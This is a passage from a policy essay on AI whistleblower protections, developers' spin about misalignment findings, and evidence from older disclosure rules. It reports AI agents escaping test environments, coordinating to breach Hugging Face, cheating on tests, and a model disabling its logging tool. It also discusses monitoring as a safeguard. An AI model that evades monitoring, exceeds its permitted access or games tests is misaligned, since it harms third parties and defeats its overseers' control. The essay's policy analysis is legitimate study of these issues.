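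Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) notes that employees can seek a court order in addition to remedies under existing law. When deciding whether to grant a temporary order, the court must consider whether the company's behaviour would deter other covered employees from speaking up. However, SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million doesn't apply to retaliation.

Other employees keep the protection of California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers reports of illegal conduct. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that this law was enough. They objected to special rules for one industry and said researchers could reasonably disagree about what counts as a substantial danger. The general law covers violations of SB 53, so the new rules mainly add protection for reporting dangers that break no law. This is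 a fairly small addition because the act sets a high threshold for danger.

### When playing down a finding is enough

SB 53 may not protect an employee who is right that the company has played down a misalignment finding. In the earlier example, a model switched off its logging tool in 12 of 1,000 coding tasks. Suppose the company treats this in its framework as an early sign that it could lose control of the model, but claims in its transparency report that the model never did it. A researcher responsible for loss-of-control tests sends the results to the Attorney General.

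SB 53 protects an employee whose job is to assess a risk the law covers if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company made a misleading statement about that risk and reports it to a permitted recipient. If the company then dismisses her, it must prove that it would have done so anyway.

Now suppose the framework doesn't cover monitoring, and the company's report describes the model as "occasionally overeager". The researcher thinks this plays down the finding. But the phrase may not violate SB 53, and 12 harmless test runs are weak grounds for believing that the company poses a substantial danger of catastrophe, so the act probably wouldn't protect her if she reported it. She might have a stronger claim under the general whistleblower law if she argued that the phrase deceived customers in breach of the state's consumer law.

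SB 53 wouldn't protect the researcher for giving the results to a newspaper, even if the transparency report were plainly false. The act doesn't forbid her from doing so, but the company could try to dismiss her or sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee. Under SB 53, protection depends on what the employee reasonably believed beforehand, so the state's view that the attack wasn't a reportable incident wouldn't settle the question. Still, few employees would want to risk their jobs on persuading a judge that they had expected more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

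### New York and the European Union

The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. An earlier version, which the Assembly committee described in 2025, protected employees and contractors and set penalties of $10,000 per violation. New York employees now rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which legislators expanded in 2021.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: section 740 | EU: Whistleblower Directive |
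|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for incident risk | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others with a work connection |
| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or a violation of any law | A breach of the AI Act or of certain other EU laws |
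| To whom | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | Supervisors and public bodies | Internal channels and public authorities |
| Does it protect disclosure to the press? | No | No | In limited circumstances |

For an employee worried about a danger that falls short of a catastrophe, New York's general law is better than California's special one. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as an exception among state laws, most of which protect only reports of illegality. But New York's law, section 740, normally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. The exceptions include an imminent and serious danger, and a reasonable belief that the employer would destroy evidence. New York also doesn't require AI developers to run an anonymous channel with monthly updates.

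Article 87 of the AI Act extended the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The Directive defines a breach to include both unlawful conduct and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. That last category could help an employee who thinks every sentence of a Model Report is accurate but the report is written to mislead officials, though the argument would be new.

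The Directive can also protect an employee who goes public, but usually only if they first reported to the authorities and received no appropriate response, generally within three months. They can go public sooner if they have good reason to believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach.

In November 2025 the European Commission opened an encrypted online tool for reporting suspected breaches directly to the AI Office. Staff can ask people who report anonymously follow-up questions without learning who they are. The EU Whistleblower Directive works through national laws, and most of the largest developers do much of their research in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably send in documents, but a European country's law is unlikely to stop an American employer from dismissing that engineer.

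The Code of Practice requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include telling workers each year about the company's whistleblower policy, using anonymous surveys to check that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks. Because these are examples, a signatory could claim to meet the commitment in other ways.

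### Disputes at AI companies

Most publicly known disputes would have been hard to bring under SB 53. In 2024, before the act existed, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns.

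The following month, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that staff needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint over NDAs*. SB 53 now bans such a restriction for covered employees when the disclosure meets the law's criteria.

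In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised his employer. Nathan Calvin of Encode had accused the company of using its legal fight with Elon Musk to intimidate supporters of SB 53, which an OpenAI executive denied. Achiam wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of using intimidation tactics*. SB 53 wouldn't have covered a social media post about lobbying even if it had been in force. Achiam's post suggests that some employees will speak without legal protection, even when they see a risk to their careers.

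In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 would put much of the burden of proof on the company in such a dispute, but only if the employee's concern met the act's criteria. Harm to children who use a chatbot would usually fall outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

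Two states have since made related allegations. Florida's Attorney General said in June 2026 that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. California's November lawsuit accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, NPR reported. The part of OpenAI's reply that NPR quoted didn't address the claim about employees. No court has ruled on either allegation.

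California's claim, if proven, would help explain why the public learned so little from inside OpenAI before July, by which time agents had been escaping their test environments for weeks. There are other possible explanations. For example, few employees may have known about the escapes, or those who did may have thought the company was dealing with them.

### The federal bill

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger is not catastrophic. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says it would also cover former employees and independent contractors. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* says a successful claimant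 could get their job back with double back pay.

These terms would fix several of SB 53's weaknesses, but the bill still protects only warnings about dangers and violations, so a researcher who objected only to the word "overeager" would have trouble using it. A separate House bill might suit that researcher better. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's office, describes protection for people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. The Commission polices deceptive business claims, whether or not they concern a catastrophe.

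Senator Chuck Grassley's bill has support outside Congress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, describes a letter from 22 groups backing it. In June 2026 he and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September he tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending in early November, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January.

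Federal legislation could also weaken the state rules. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law, according to the office of the bill's co-author. It is unclear whether this would include SB 53's whistleblower rules, which are in California's Labor Code.

### Evidence from corporate fraud

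Research on accounting fraud gives some idea of how much employees reveal. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. The study can't show how many frauds stayed hidden, so the 17% is not the chance that an employee will expose a given fraud.

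In 82% of the cases that named the employee who spoke up, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their job significantly changed. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% in industries where such rewards were unavailable. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, but the size of the gap suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

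Whistleblower rewards may prevent fraud as well as expose it. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) studied a federal law that since 2010 has offered whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in successful SEC cases with sanctions above $1 million. Some companies already faced similar incentives under state laws because state pension funds owned their shares. Compared with those companies, the ones that first faced such incentives under the federal law became an estimated 12% to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud.

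SB 53 will probably have a smaller effect on how developers report misalignment, because it offers no reward and covers fewer employees. Accounting fraud also breaks definite rules, while much of the spin in a system card is lawful. Protected reporting should therefore mainly discourage false statements and hidden test results, and do little to change words like "overeager". But AI safety researchers may care more about the public consequences of their work than the average accountant does, and the 2024 letter suggests that some will speak up without being paid.

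Adding a whistleblower reward to SB 53 would achieve little at the law's current penalties. A 30% share of the maximum penalty for one violation would be $300,000, about 15% of the equity that Kokotajlo put at risk.

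## Whether the laws restrain exaggeration

Fines, lawsuits and protected reporting mostly threaten a developer that plays a finding down. But a developer can also gain by spinning a finding to sound more dramatic than the evidence supports.

### What a developer gains from drama

Alarming news about a model also advertises what the model can do. On 21 July, OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. It also argued that models with such skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The headline of OpenAI's statement (2026) described the company and its victim, Hugging Face, as partners addressing a security incident.

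Heather Ceylan, the security chief at the software company Box, thought the PR spin was "a little too clean", because OpenAI got to display a frightening capability while appearing responsible (Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). Mint's editorial *OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face* noted that sceptics might dismiss such events as "pre-listing theatrics", since OpenAI and Anthropic were both looking to raise money from public investors.

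The best reply is in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, which calls the idea of a marketing stunt ridiculous. OpenAI lost control of its models and didn't notice for days, and the writer, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, doubts that looking powerful was worth looking unable to control them. This is convincing about the attack itself but less so about how OpenAI described it. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI had little choice about admitting its part, but it did choose its wording.

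A week later, Sam Altman was in Washington pressing for a quick rollout of OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). That gave OpenAI a reason to sound both formidable and in control.

Dramatic framing can also shift blame from the company to the model. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that the message was "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* applies the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink", which means something that absorbs blame so that nobody has to answer for a decision. A sentence that exaggerates how uncontrollable a model is can therefore also play down its developer's carelessness.

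### The dispute over "rogue"

In its complaint, the California Department of Justice objects to "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" and blames press reports and OpenAI's "self-serving statements" for evoking them. The passage doesn't quote OpenAI using the word "rogue", and OpenAI's main account of the attack, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), refers to "misaligned" behaviour instead.

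Journalists did use the word "rogue". Two days after OpenAI's admission, NPR published *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. In November, AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the agents "went rogue", although the lawsuit it covered rejects that description. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* advises reporters on how to avoid such language.

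OpenAI didn't coin "warning shot" either. Common Dreams reported that the researcher Theo Bearman called the attack "a quintessential warning shot", and Axios used the phrase in July, a month before OpenAI did. OpenAI called the attack a warning shot "for us and for the world", which includes the company among those warned, although its own agents had carried out the attack.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to "misaligned" and "autonomous" as well. They argue that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour rather than management's decisions risk helping the company defend itself. The company can then argue that nobody could have predicted what the model did.

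OpenAI has a good case for its wording. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they combined several previously unknown security flaws to do it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI, said it felt "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News). OpenAI also expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon, so other companies needed to hear about the attack. In its August post, OpenAI admits fault, saying that the attack "should never have occurred".

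The same post supports California's case that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test more than 100-fold. Those protections already existed, but OpenAI had not applied them to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. OpenAI had given very persistent agents problems that might have no solution, and it now trains its models to stop safely in such cases.

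Another of OpenAI's figures is weaker evidence for California. The company calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved that system using what it learned from the attack, so the figure doesn't show that the July version would have worked as well.

Some escape was probably foreseeable, because staff had seen disallowed internet access in late May. It was much harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to attack another company. California also uses dramatic language when it helps its case. In its complaint, the state quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which is similar to the science-fiction language it objects to.

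Platformer argues that AI companies are responsible for their models' behaviour and do not fully control those models. A fair description should include both points. OpenAI ran its agents without its usual safeguards or monitoring, and the agents broke into another company, though nobody had told them to.

### OpenAI's call to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to amend SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted two changes:

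- developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information
- developers would need stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around internal security controls

In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company had advocated a duty to give prompt written notice to organisations whose systems a model breaches.

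Press accounts disagree about which bill OpenAI had previously opposed. It formally opposed SB 1047, arguing in a letter to Senator Wiener dated 21 August 2024 that the federal government should regulate frontier models (OpenAI, 2024). Engadget, referring to SB 53, wrote that OpenAI opposed "the bill in 2024", but SB 53 didn't exist then.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. A state Senate analysis of the bill from that September does not list OpenAI among the registered supporters or opponents, and the opponents it lists are mostly business and technology trade groups. But a month earlier, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state requirements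 if they signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and was already working with the federal testing centre, so it would have qualified almost immediately.

The letter never mentions SB 53, so Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* seems about right in describing OpenAI as signalling opposition without naming the bill. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company backed SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

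OpenAI says it changed its position because it learned from events. Lehane wrote that the company now supported some bills it had not endorsed before because of the recent jump in capabilities. Its conduct fits this account. Within days of the request, it said that, without waiting for a law, it already required monitoring of its more capable models whenever they used tools in training or evaluation.

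The request also looks like an attempt to shape the rule. If an agent took over OpenAI's own servers, as agents did in July, the takeover would not be a "serious incident" under OpenAI's definition, because no third party was involved. Hijacking a website might not count either if the site held nothing confidential, although the September proposal would cover damage to protected systems. Under a duty to notify victims, the public would have to rely on those victims to disclose incidents. Neither August request dealt with how developers describe incidents. Lehane did support wider federal reporting but had not yet decided which incidents it should cover.

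A third possibility is that OpenAI wanted to raise its rivals' costs. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. Lehane wants frontier safety rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, so Kimura's argument is weaker for start-ups than for large competitors that have not yet built such monitoring. OpenAI had already paid for its own monitoring, so a legal duty would cost it little extra.

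However, a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would also want the rule to bind its rivals. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought government intervention was still necessary because only the leading companies were in a position to slow down. OpenAI's support for a rule that burdens competitors is therefore weak evidence of its motive. A better test would be whether it supports rules that burden OpenAI itself, such as a duty to publish every loss of control.

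### What the ban can do about exaggeration

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to exaggeration as well as understatement. It would plausibly cover a developer's claim that its model had planned an attack on a power grid when the model had only answered a quiz about power grids.

Precautionary wording is much harder to challenge, and a developer that tests less can truthfully make more alarming statements. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 20 test runs. If its true rate of misbehaviour were 10%, there would still be a 12% chance of this result, so the developer can honestly write that it "cannot rule out" a 10% rate. After 100 clean runs, it could no longer honestly write this, because the chance of that result at a 10% rate would be about 1 in 38,000.

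The wording can be reasonable when a mistake would be dangerous, as with GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity rating. A developer could make the wording more informative by adding the number of tests it ran and the results, but the ban doesn't clearly require this.

Qualifications also disappear when other people repeat a claim. On 25 August, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that OpenAI's Astra model had "hit a critical safety threshold". The next day, OpenAI wrote only that its Astra-class models "may have" critical cyber capabilities. It did not give Astra the Critical rating until the following week.

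The ban doesn't apply to journalists or commentators. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) mainly criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who described the agents as a civilisation whose members "sacrificed" themselves. Olson considers OpenAI's explanation less cinematic because it emphasised persistence and cheating on tests. But OpenAI also supplied some of the drama. Unlike its drier technical report, its blog post for a wider audience has more than a dozen excerpts from the agents' reasoning and messages, including "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!" The excerpts are presumably accurate, so a prosecutor would have little basis for a case under the ban.

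### How penalties can produce too many reports

Exaggeration can also mean reporting too much. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, studied this in banks, which must report transactions they suspect are money laundering. A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a transaction that authorities later prosecute, but pays no fine for reporting an innocent one. It also can't fit everything it knows into a short report, so officials mostly learn only whether it filed one.

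Suppose an AI developer faces the same incentives. It sees 1,000 unusual events a month, of which 50 are serious, and a quick check classifies each event correctly 90% of the time. The check flags 45 serious events and 95 harmless ones, so a flagged event has a 32% chance of being serious. An event the check clears has a 0.6% chance. In Takáts's notation, the chance for a flagged event is αδ / (1 − α − δ + 2αδ), where α is the share of serious events and δ is the accuracy of the check.

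Filing a report costs $2,000, and officials have a one-in-ten chance of discovering a serious event that the developer didn't report. With a $1 million fine, not reporting costs the developer an average of about $32,000 for a flagged event and about $580 for a cleared one, so it reports only flagged events. With a $10 million fine, not reporting a cleared event costs about $5,800 on average, so the developer reports everything.

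| | $1 million fine | $10 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 140 | 1,000 |
| Serious events among them | 45 | 50 |
| Share of reports that are serious | 32% | 5% |
| Serious events found if officials can investigate 140 reports | 45 | About 7 |

The larger fine leads to reports of five additional serious events, but officials can no longer tell which reports matter. Takáts wrote in the version published in 2011 that more reports can mean less information.

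He proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, which would discourage banks from filing weak ones. He also concluded that fines should fall as the harm from money laundering rises, because officials would investigate serious harm more thoroughly, which already gives banks a stronger reason to report.

Takáts cited as evidence that American fines and reports had both risen while prosecutions fell, and that regulators had noticed "defensive filing". Prosecutions can fall for other reasons, so this is only suggestive. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is encouraging for regulators who check companies' work, though the comparison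 doesn't show the effect of higher fines.

### Whether the AI rules create this risk

The American AI laws match Takáts's model in one respect, because a "short and plain statement" leaves out most of what the developer knows. In other respects they discourage over-reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services thought that even the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. The legal risk of explaining in writing why an incident qualifies also deters reports, as a reporting fee would.

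The fines are also small. In the example, the developer starts reporting everything once the fine passes about $3.4 million, which is more than the maximum penalty per violation in California or New York. The European ceiling is far higher, but the EU's definition depends on actual harm, and its longer reports give officials more information. The example's numbers are invented, so they show only the direction of the effect.

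There are also few frontier developers. If OpenAI had reported all 80 or more losses of control it allegedly admitted to, a small team could have read every report. For now, officials are much more likely to receive too few reports than too many.

That could change if California adopts a broader definition and a 48-hour deadline, because companies would have less time to separate serious events from trivial ones. Raising fines at the same time would add to the pressure. A simple precaution would be to require developers to rate each incident's severity and state their confidence, so that officials could sort the reports even if companies filed too many.

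Published risk ratings are probably more prone to exaggeration than incident reports. A developer that rates a model too low may be sued if something goes wrong, but few people will complain if it rates a model too high and nothing happens. Readers may then gradually stop paying attention to high ratings. The main restraint on exaggeration is that a high rating can require the developer to add expensive safeguards under its own framework. OpenAI weakened that restraint in February by narrowly interpreting which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex's rating required.

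## What happened under older disclosure rules

The AI laws are too new to have much of a record. But researchers have studied how some companies responded to older laws that required them to disclose drug trial results, toxic releases, mine safety violations, cyberattacks and crashes of automated cars.

Most research on older disclosure rules is about whether companies reported on time or became safer. Only the research on clinical trials measures spin directly, which makes it the closest comparison with AI.

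### Clinical trials

Before a trial starts, researchers are supposed to name a primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment works. If the difference between groups on that measure is small enough to be due to chance, the trial has a null result, and the researchers have a reason to draw attention to something else.

Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, measured how often authors put spin on null results. Among 616 trial reports published in December 2006, they found 72 with a clear primary outcome and a null result. Two readers checked each of these for spin, meaning any presentation that made the treatment look beneficial despite the null result or drew attention away from that result.

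Spin appeared in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts and 50% of the full papers. It was less common in the results sections, at 38% of abstracts and 29% of full papers. Authors have less freedom in a results section because they have to report the numbers.

Spin also influences experts. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment in which 300 clinicians with trial experience each read an abstract of a cancer trial with a null result. Those who read a version rewritten to contain spin rated the treatment as more beneficial.

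The papers in Boutron and colleagues' sample came out before Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, so they show what spin looked like without the law. The act requires the sponsors of many trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and post the results there in tables, but it doesn't regulate what authors write in a journal.

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) compared 142 trials from before and after the act. The trials supported the approval of 37 neurological and psychiatric drugs by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2005 and 2014. FDA reviewers had assessed each trial themselves, so the researchers could compare the journal article with an expert reading of the same data. For example, an article on the fibromyalgia drug milnacipran reported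 significant improvements in pain, while the FDA found no significant effect on pain alone.

| Trials that the FDA did not consider positive | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Not published | 10 | 0 |
| Published with a misleading interpretation | 7 | 1 |
| Published with an interpretation matching the FDA's | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 29 | 6 |

If the act had only moved spin rather than reduced it, trials that companies would once have hidden should have appeared in misleading journal articles, but five of the six did not. This is the best evidence from any industry that a disclosure duty can reduce spin, but six trials are very few, and one more misleading article would have raised the share from a sixth to a third. Zou and colleagues write in their discussion that no misleading articles remained, but their table lists one. Medical journals had also started to require trial registration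 in 2005, so the act may not be the only cause of the improvement.

All 41 of the later trials in this sample had posted their results on the website. Compliance was much worse among trials in general. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019 under a rule clarifying the act. Sponsors had posted results for 41% of them within the one-year deadline and for 64% overall. The share posted on time had stopped improving in July 2018.

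The FDA could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial with overdue results. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the agency could have collected over $4 billion, but found no public record of any enforcement under the rule. The FDA told them it wanted voluntary compliance.

In March 2026, the FDA (2026) again asked for voluntary compliance, in a message to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, after finding that about 30% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results on the website. It had earlier agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused a petition to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

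The FDA's commissioner accuses companies of suppressing unfavourable results. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, Wicks and Clissold (2026), two lawyers who write about FDA rules, attribute most reporting failures to missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. DeVito and colleagues' findings give some support to each side. Sponsors that ran many trials were far more likely to report, which suggests that competent administration matters. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported.

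Even without fines, a legal duty seems to increase reporting. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that researchers had posted results for 46% of 1,091 trials, compared with 77% in another study of trials under a federal mandate. The two groups of trials differ in other ways, so the duty may explain only part of the gap.

Registration's effect on how authors write is less clear. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* examined acupuncture trials with null results and found spin in the abstracts of 13 of the 27 trials registered in advance and 17 of the 26 unregistered trials. The difference is only about four trials, and careful researchers may be more likely to register. In children's dentistry, *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found spin in 40 of 51 abstracts with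 null results. Many dental trials fall outside the American law, so this result is little evidence of the law's effect, but it shows that spin is still common in medical research.

Registration also let DeVito and colleagues count the missing results, because each trial was on a public list before anyone knew how it would turn out. AI laws don't require developers to announce a misalignment test before they run it, so nobody can count the missing results from those tests.

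### Toxic releases

In 1986, Congress required American manufacturers to report every year how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. Each factory fills in a standard form, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory.

Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, according to *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001). Most of the decline came early, with a 37% drop in the first five years and a 10% drop in the next five. EPA officials thought that factories had made the cheap changes first and that a growing economy made later cuts harder. A 1990 law on air pollution also pushed emissions down, so the inventory can't explain the whole decline.

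Graham and Miller's figures leave out the chemicals that the EPA added or removed and the industries that joined in 1998, so those changes don't explain the fall. But changes in how factories measured their releases could explain some of it. The law lets factories estimate, so a factory could report a lower figure by changing its method without releasing any less.

In *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?*, Natan and Miller (1998) surveyed factories by telephone to try to separate real reductions from reductions that existed only on paper. They asked how much of the change came from plant operations and production levels. EPA air monitors, which provide a physical check, didn't always show falls as large as those that factories reported.

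Statisticians can also look for signs of invented numbers. In many large sets of real figures, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Factories' reported emissions of lead and nitric acid didn't fit this pattern, which suggested that some of the reports were inaccurate. The inventory as a whole fits it, so there is little sign of widespread manipulation. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) found that the lead figures became more accurate.

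The safest conclusion is that a good part of the decline was real and that the total overstates it, though these checks don't give a single figure for how much.

Factories could also report lower releases without producing less waste, because waste that a factory recycles or treats doesn't count as a release. Between 1991 and 1999, reported releases fell by 28% while total reported waste from production rose by 5%. This was still an improvement, since manufacturing output grew by 48% and recycling is better than dumping, but the release figures alone didn't show the rise in total waste.

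Some pollution also moved from one place to another. Between 1993 and 1998, the amount of toxic waste that factories buried on their own land rose by 24%, and the amount they sent elsewhere for disposal rose by 53%. Disclosure probably didn't cause this shift. EPA officials called some of the factories and learned that a large metal recycler had raised its prices, which made landfill the cheaper option. Anyone could see the shift because the form recorded air, water and land separately.

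The inventory had more influence once an outside group made it easier to read. In 1998, the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website where people could enter their postcode, see which local factories released toxic chemicals and complain to the company's president. Almost immediately, the head of the chemical industry's trade association warned members that they would have to cut their releases further.

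Self-reported figures can also make a company look worse than it is. ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate what looked like dangerous emissions in Portland, but the figures turned out to be wrong. Regulators can change a set reporting format, too. In December 2006, the EPA issued a rule that let more factories file a short certificate instead of detailed figures, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. Congress reversed the change in 2009.

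### Mine safety

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mining companies that file with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The government already published those records online, so the act gave the public almost no new information and only put the records where investors would see them.

Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) used this to study the effect of attention alone. They compared mines whose owners had to file with the SEC with mines whose owners didn't, before and after the rule. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, reports that the study covered 151 SEC-registered owners. These owners' mines received about 11% fewer safety citations per inspection hour and had 13% fewer injuries, compared with the other mines. Christensen and colleagues report a fall of about 11% for both in an abstract. The mines also became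 somewhat less productive, as one would expect if they were spending more effort on safety.

Using two measures makes the result more convincing. Mine operators report their own injuries and might leave some out, but federal inspectors write the citations.

Investors did react to the filings. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an earlier version of the study, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value when they disclosed an imminent danger order, which requires a mine to withdraw workers from a dangerous area. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $3.9 million, almost four times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

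The study didn't examine how companies described their records, so it can't show whether they used more spin elsewhere in their reports. But they had little room for it in the required section, where a company with 40 citations would have to print that number rather than call them "occasional", even if it also called its safety culture excellent.

The study suggests that getting people to read information that is already public can by itself change behaviour. In AI, a misalignment result published deep inside a system card might have more effect if it also appeared in a document that investors or large customers read before they commit money.

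### Cyberattacks on public companies

In July 2023, the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must describe the attack's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the company. The rule took effect that December for most companies.

The deadline runs from the company's own decision that the attack is material, so it is less strict than it looks. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay", which leaves room for a long investigation. California's deadline for AI incidents, which runs from discovery, has a similar weakness.

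In early filings, companies often avoided saying whether an attack was material. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that hackers linked to the Russian state had read its senior leaders' emails. It used the section meant for material attacks, but said the attack had not materially affected its operations and that it hadn't yet decided whether a financial impact was likely. Other companies used similar language. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed filings from roughly the first year and found that fewer than 10% described a material impact.

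This isn't necessarily spin, since companies had to file before they knew much, and many attacks do little financial damage. Some companies probably filed too readily for fear of missing the deadline. In May 2024, the SEC official responsible for the filings asked companies to use a different section of the form, meant for voluntary announcements, unless they had decided an attack was material. Many then did so. The change made the section for material attacks more informative, but it also gave companies a less alarming place to announce an attack while they decided whether it was material.

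The rule therefore sped up some announcements without making them much more informative. There is no good count of spin in cyberattack announcements before and after the rule, so it is unclear whether spin grew or shrank overall.

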